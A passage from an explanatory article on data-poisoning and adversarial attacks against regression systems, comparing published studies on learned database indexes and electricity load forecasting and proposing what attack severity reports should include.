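It isn't clear how much of that slowdown required an attacker. Jue's white-box attacker looked inside the index and put keys next to its most crowded stretches, while the black-box attacker picked keys at random from the whole range without using measured lookup times. By the end, the random keys often did as much damage as the carefully chosen ones. Jue concludes that even unsophisticated attackers are a threat, but ordinary growth could also add many widely scattered keys, so the result could equally mean that ALEX slows down under this kind of growth. Jue recognises the problem and argues that experiments need a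 control in which the new keys are real. The comparison with a traditional B-tree doesn't help here because it covered only the keys inserted before the index was built.

An attack on the PGM-index can do damage without increasing the prediction error much. The index covers the keys with a series of straight lines and starts a new line whenever the error would exceed a fixed limit, such as 128 positions. False keys can't push the error past that limit, so they can only force the index to use more lines, which take up more memory.

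Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, designed an attack that does this. With one false key for every ten clean ones, the index grew by up to 120 times, while lookups took at most 1.22 times as long. The table compares the attacked PGM-index with a B+-tree, a common variety of B-tree, holding the same keys:

| Dataset | Growth of the PGM-index | PGM-index after the attack | B+-tree after the attack | Lookup time, PGM-index | Lookup time, B+-tree |
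|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCSB | 120 times | 1.2 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.79 μs | 0.80 μs |
| Longitudes | 6.73 times | 1.4 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.85 μs | 0.80 μs |
| Amzn | 2.50 times | 10.5 MB | 62.3 MB | 0.96 μs | 0.95 μs |
| Face | 1.46 times | 5.9 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.78 μs | 0.80 μs |

The 120-fold growth is an increase from about 0.01 MB to 1.2 MB, which is negligible on almost any server. The index for Amzn grew only 2.5-fold but used about 6 MB more. A related index, PGM++, grew 35,770-fold on the YCSB data, from roughly 50 bytes to 1.7 MB. Ratios like these mostly reflect how small the clean index was.

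Even after the attack, the PGM-index was much smaller than the B+-tree in all four rows, as Sato and colleagues point out for Amzn. Its main loss was its advantage in speed. An owner who chose a learned index to save memory would still be better off with it, but one who chose it for faster lookups might not be.

The attacker must also know every clean key and insert false ones before the database builds the index. For YCSB, which has 200 million keys, that means inserting 20 million false keys. Calculating the false keys took 1 to 15 hours, depending on the dataset. The attack was stronger when the attacker knew the exact error limit, but it still worked without it.

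Sato and colleagues note that PGM-based indexes are used in Manticore Search, a search engine, and Infinity, a database for AI applications. They ran their experiments on benchmark data and didn't attack either product.

### Electricity forecasts

Electricity companies decide a day ahead which power stations to run, based on a forecast of demand. If the forecast is too high, they pay for stations they don't need. If it is too low, they may have to buy expensive power at short notice or cut off some customers (load shedding).

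In a small example of how unevenly the costs can fall, two generators can each supply 100 MW. Running the second costs an extra £2,000 an hour, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs £5,000. Both prices are invented, and the example ignores other costs.

| Actual demand | Forecast | Generators running | What happens | Extra cost in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 95 MW | 1 | Nothing | £0 |
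| 90 MW | 110 MW | 2 | The second generator runs for no reason | £2,000 |
| 110 MW | 130 MW | 2 | Nothing | £0 |
| 110 MW | 90 MW | 1 | Customers go without 10 MW | £48,000 |

The last figure is £50,000 for the unmet demand minus the £2,000 saved on the second generator. The last three rows all have an error of 20 MW, but their costs range from nothing to £48,000 because an error costs money only if it changes which generators run.

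*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a larger simulation of this kind, based on hourly demand in Switzerland from 2015 to 2017. The attacker alters the temperature forecasts that the load forecasting model takes from an outside weather service, but can't change the model itself or the demand records. The alterations are at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2 degrees Celsius).

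The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, so they either design the attack on a substitute model or query the real one. An attacker who queries the real model can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each temperature slightly and seeing how the forecast changes. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand for three types of neural network.

| Forecasting model | No attack | Attack using a substitute model | Attack using queries |
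|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute models were trained on the same data as the real ones, so the middle column of results probably overstates how well an attacker would do. The query attack needs access to the model but no data. An attacker could realistically have that access where companies sell forecasts as an online service.

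The harm these errors cause depends on how much spare capacity the grid keeps. The simulated grid has seven generators and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. If actual demand is 9,000 MW and the forecast is 1.6% too low, the forecast plus the reserve is about 9,120 MW, which is enough. If the forecast is 10% too low, the total is about 8,340 MW, which leaves the grid about 660 MW short unless the generators already running can produce more.

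Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, extended the analysis to two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 connection points. Their cost measure, which is close to the harm formula above, adds up the daily cost of generating power, starting and stopping generators, and any load shedding. They plan generation using the attacked forecast, then calculate the costs using actual demand.

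On the smaller grid, the attack caused load shedding with high probability under various settings. On the larger one, altering the forecasts in a limited number of places was enough to threaten the whole system. The location of an error matters because power lines have limited capacity, so spare generation in one region can't always reach another. An attacker who knows the grid's layout can choose the most damaging places, and the average error over the whole grid wouldn't show that the errors were concentrated there.

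These simulations use simplified rules. The Swiss one ignores the limits of power lines, which probably understates the harm from the attack. It also has only two stages, planning the day before and dispatching power on the day, whereas real operators can revise their plans in between and import electricity, so this simplification probably overstates the harm. The results are good evidence that small changes to weather data can disrupt a grid's planning, but weak evidence of what an attack on a real grid would cost.

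### Simulations and real attacks

The evidence in these three areas stops at different points on the way from error to harm:

| System | What researchers measured | What they didn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dosing | Changes in predicted doses | Which doses doctors would prescribe, and what would happen to patients |
| Learned indexes | Lookup time and memory on real computers | Effects on the users of a working database |
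| Electricity demand | Simulated schedules, operating costs and load shedding | Costs on a real grid with operators who can react |

The index studies have the most direct evidence, because the researchers timed real software, but they found some of the mildest effects. The warfarin study has the most worrying numbers, but they are the furthest removed from any actual injury. Ranking the three by their headline percentages would therefore be a mistake.

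None of these studies documents an attack on a regression system that people were relying on. The researchers ran all the attacks themselves, on datasets, test software or simulated grids. Jagielski and colleagues list earlier practical demonstrations of poisoning against spam filters, malware detectors and other systems, but these were also academic, and almost all of the systems were classifiers.

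A successful attack could look like an ordinary fault, so a lack of confirmed attacks wouldn't show that none happen. A model's errors can also rise when house prices change, when sensors wear out, or after an unusual winter. Jue notes that skewed data from normal growth or from moving a database can resemble the effects of an attack on a learned index, and suggests that such data may have caused some of the damage in earlier experiments. A company that sees its errors rise may retrain the model without looking for the cause.

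The possibility of hidden attacks isn't evidence that they are common. For now, simulations can show which systems would be easy to damage and how badly, but they can't measure how often anyone tries to damage them.

### What a severity report should state

To decide whether to worry about an attack, people need to be able to work out the harm it would do in their own system. A single ratio, such as "the error rose 120-fold", doesn't give them enough information to do that.

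A severity report should start with the clean baseline in ordinary units, such as milligrams, pounds or megabytes. It should then give the tolerance and the coverage at that tolerance, or at several tolerances if users' needs differ. Quantiles of the error show whether the damage is spread evenly or falls on a few people, and reporting overestimates and underestimates separately shows the direction of the errors. The warfarin study would have been more informative if its table had included the signs of the errors.

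Attacker access covers what the attacker knew, which values they could change, how much data they controlled, and whether percentages are poisoning fractions or poison-to-clean ratios. For example, an attack that needs 20 million false keys is a different threat from one that needs a single weather feed.

The report should also say which data the researchers used to train the model, design the attack and measure the damage, because the choice can greatly change the result. For example, the errors that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report for household electricity forecasts cover only the time steps they attacked.

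Finally, the report should include the cost of the affected decisions and the time to detection and recovery. The table lists all of these items for the (4,0) attack on the running example, again with a cost of 1 per unit of overestimate and 5 per unit of underestimate. The tolerance, the number of predictions and the times are assumptions.

| Item | Entry for the (4,0) attack |
|---|---|
| Clean baseline | No error on any of the five points |
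| Tolerance | 0.3 |
| Coverage | 80% |
| Error quantiles | Half of the errors are 0.5 or less, and the largest is 1.5; one is an overestimate and three are underestimates |
| Attacker access | Knows all the data; adds one point with both values between 0 and 4, a poisoning fraction of 16.7% |
| Data split | Errors measured on the five clean training points, with no separate test set |
| Cost | 15.5 for five predictions, or 3.1 each |
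| Time to detection and recovery | 10 days to detect and 2 to recover, at 100 predictions a day |
| Total harm | 1,200 predictions × 3.1 = 3,720 |

The times are usually the hardest entries to fill in, because an experiment on a fixed dataset has no defender who might notice the attack. Researchers can still report the cost per day, which is 310 here, and let the people who run the system multiply it by the number of days they think an attack would go unnoticed. Researchers could also run the attack in a copy of the system and time how long the usual checks take to raise an alarm.
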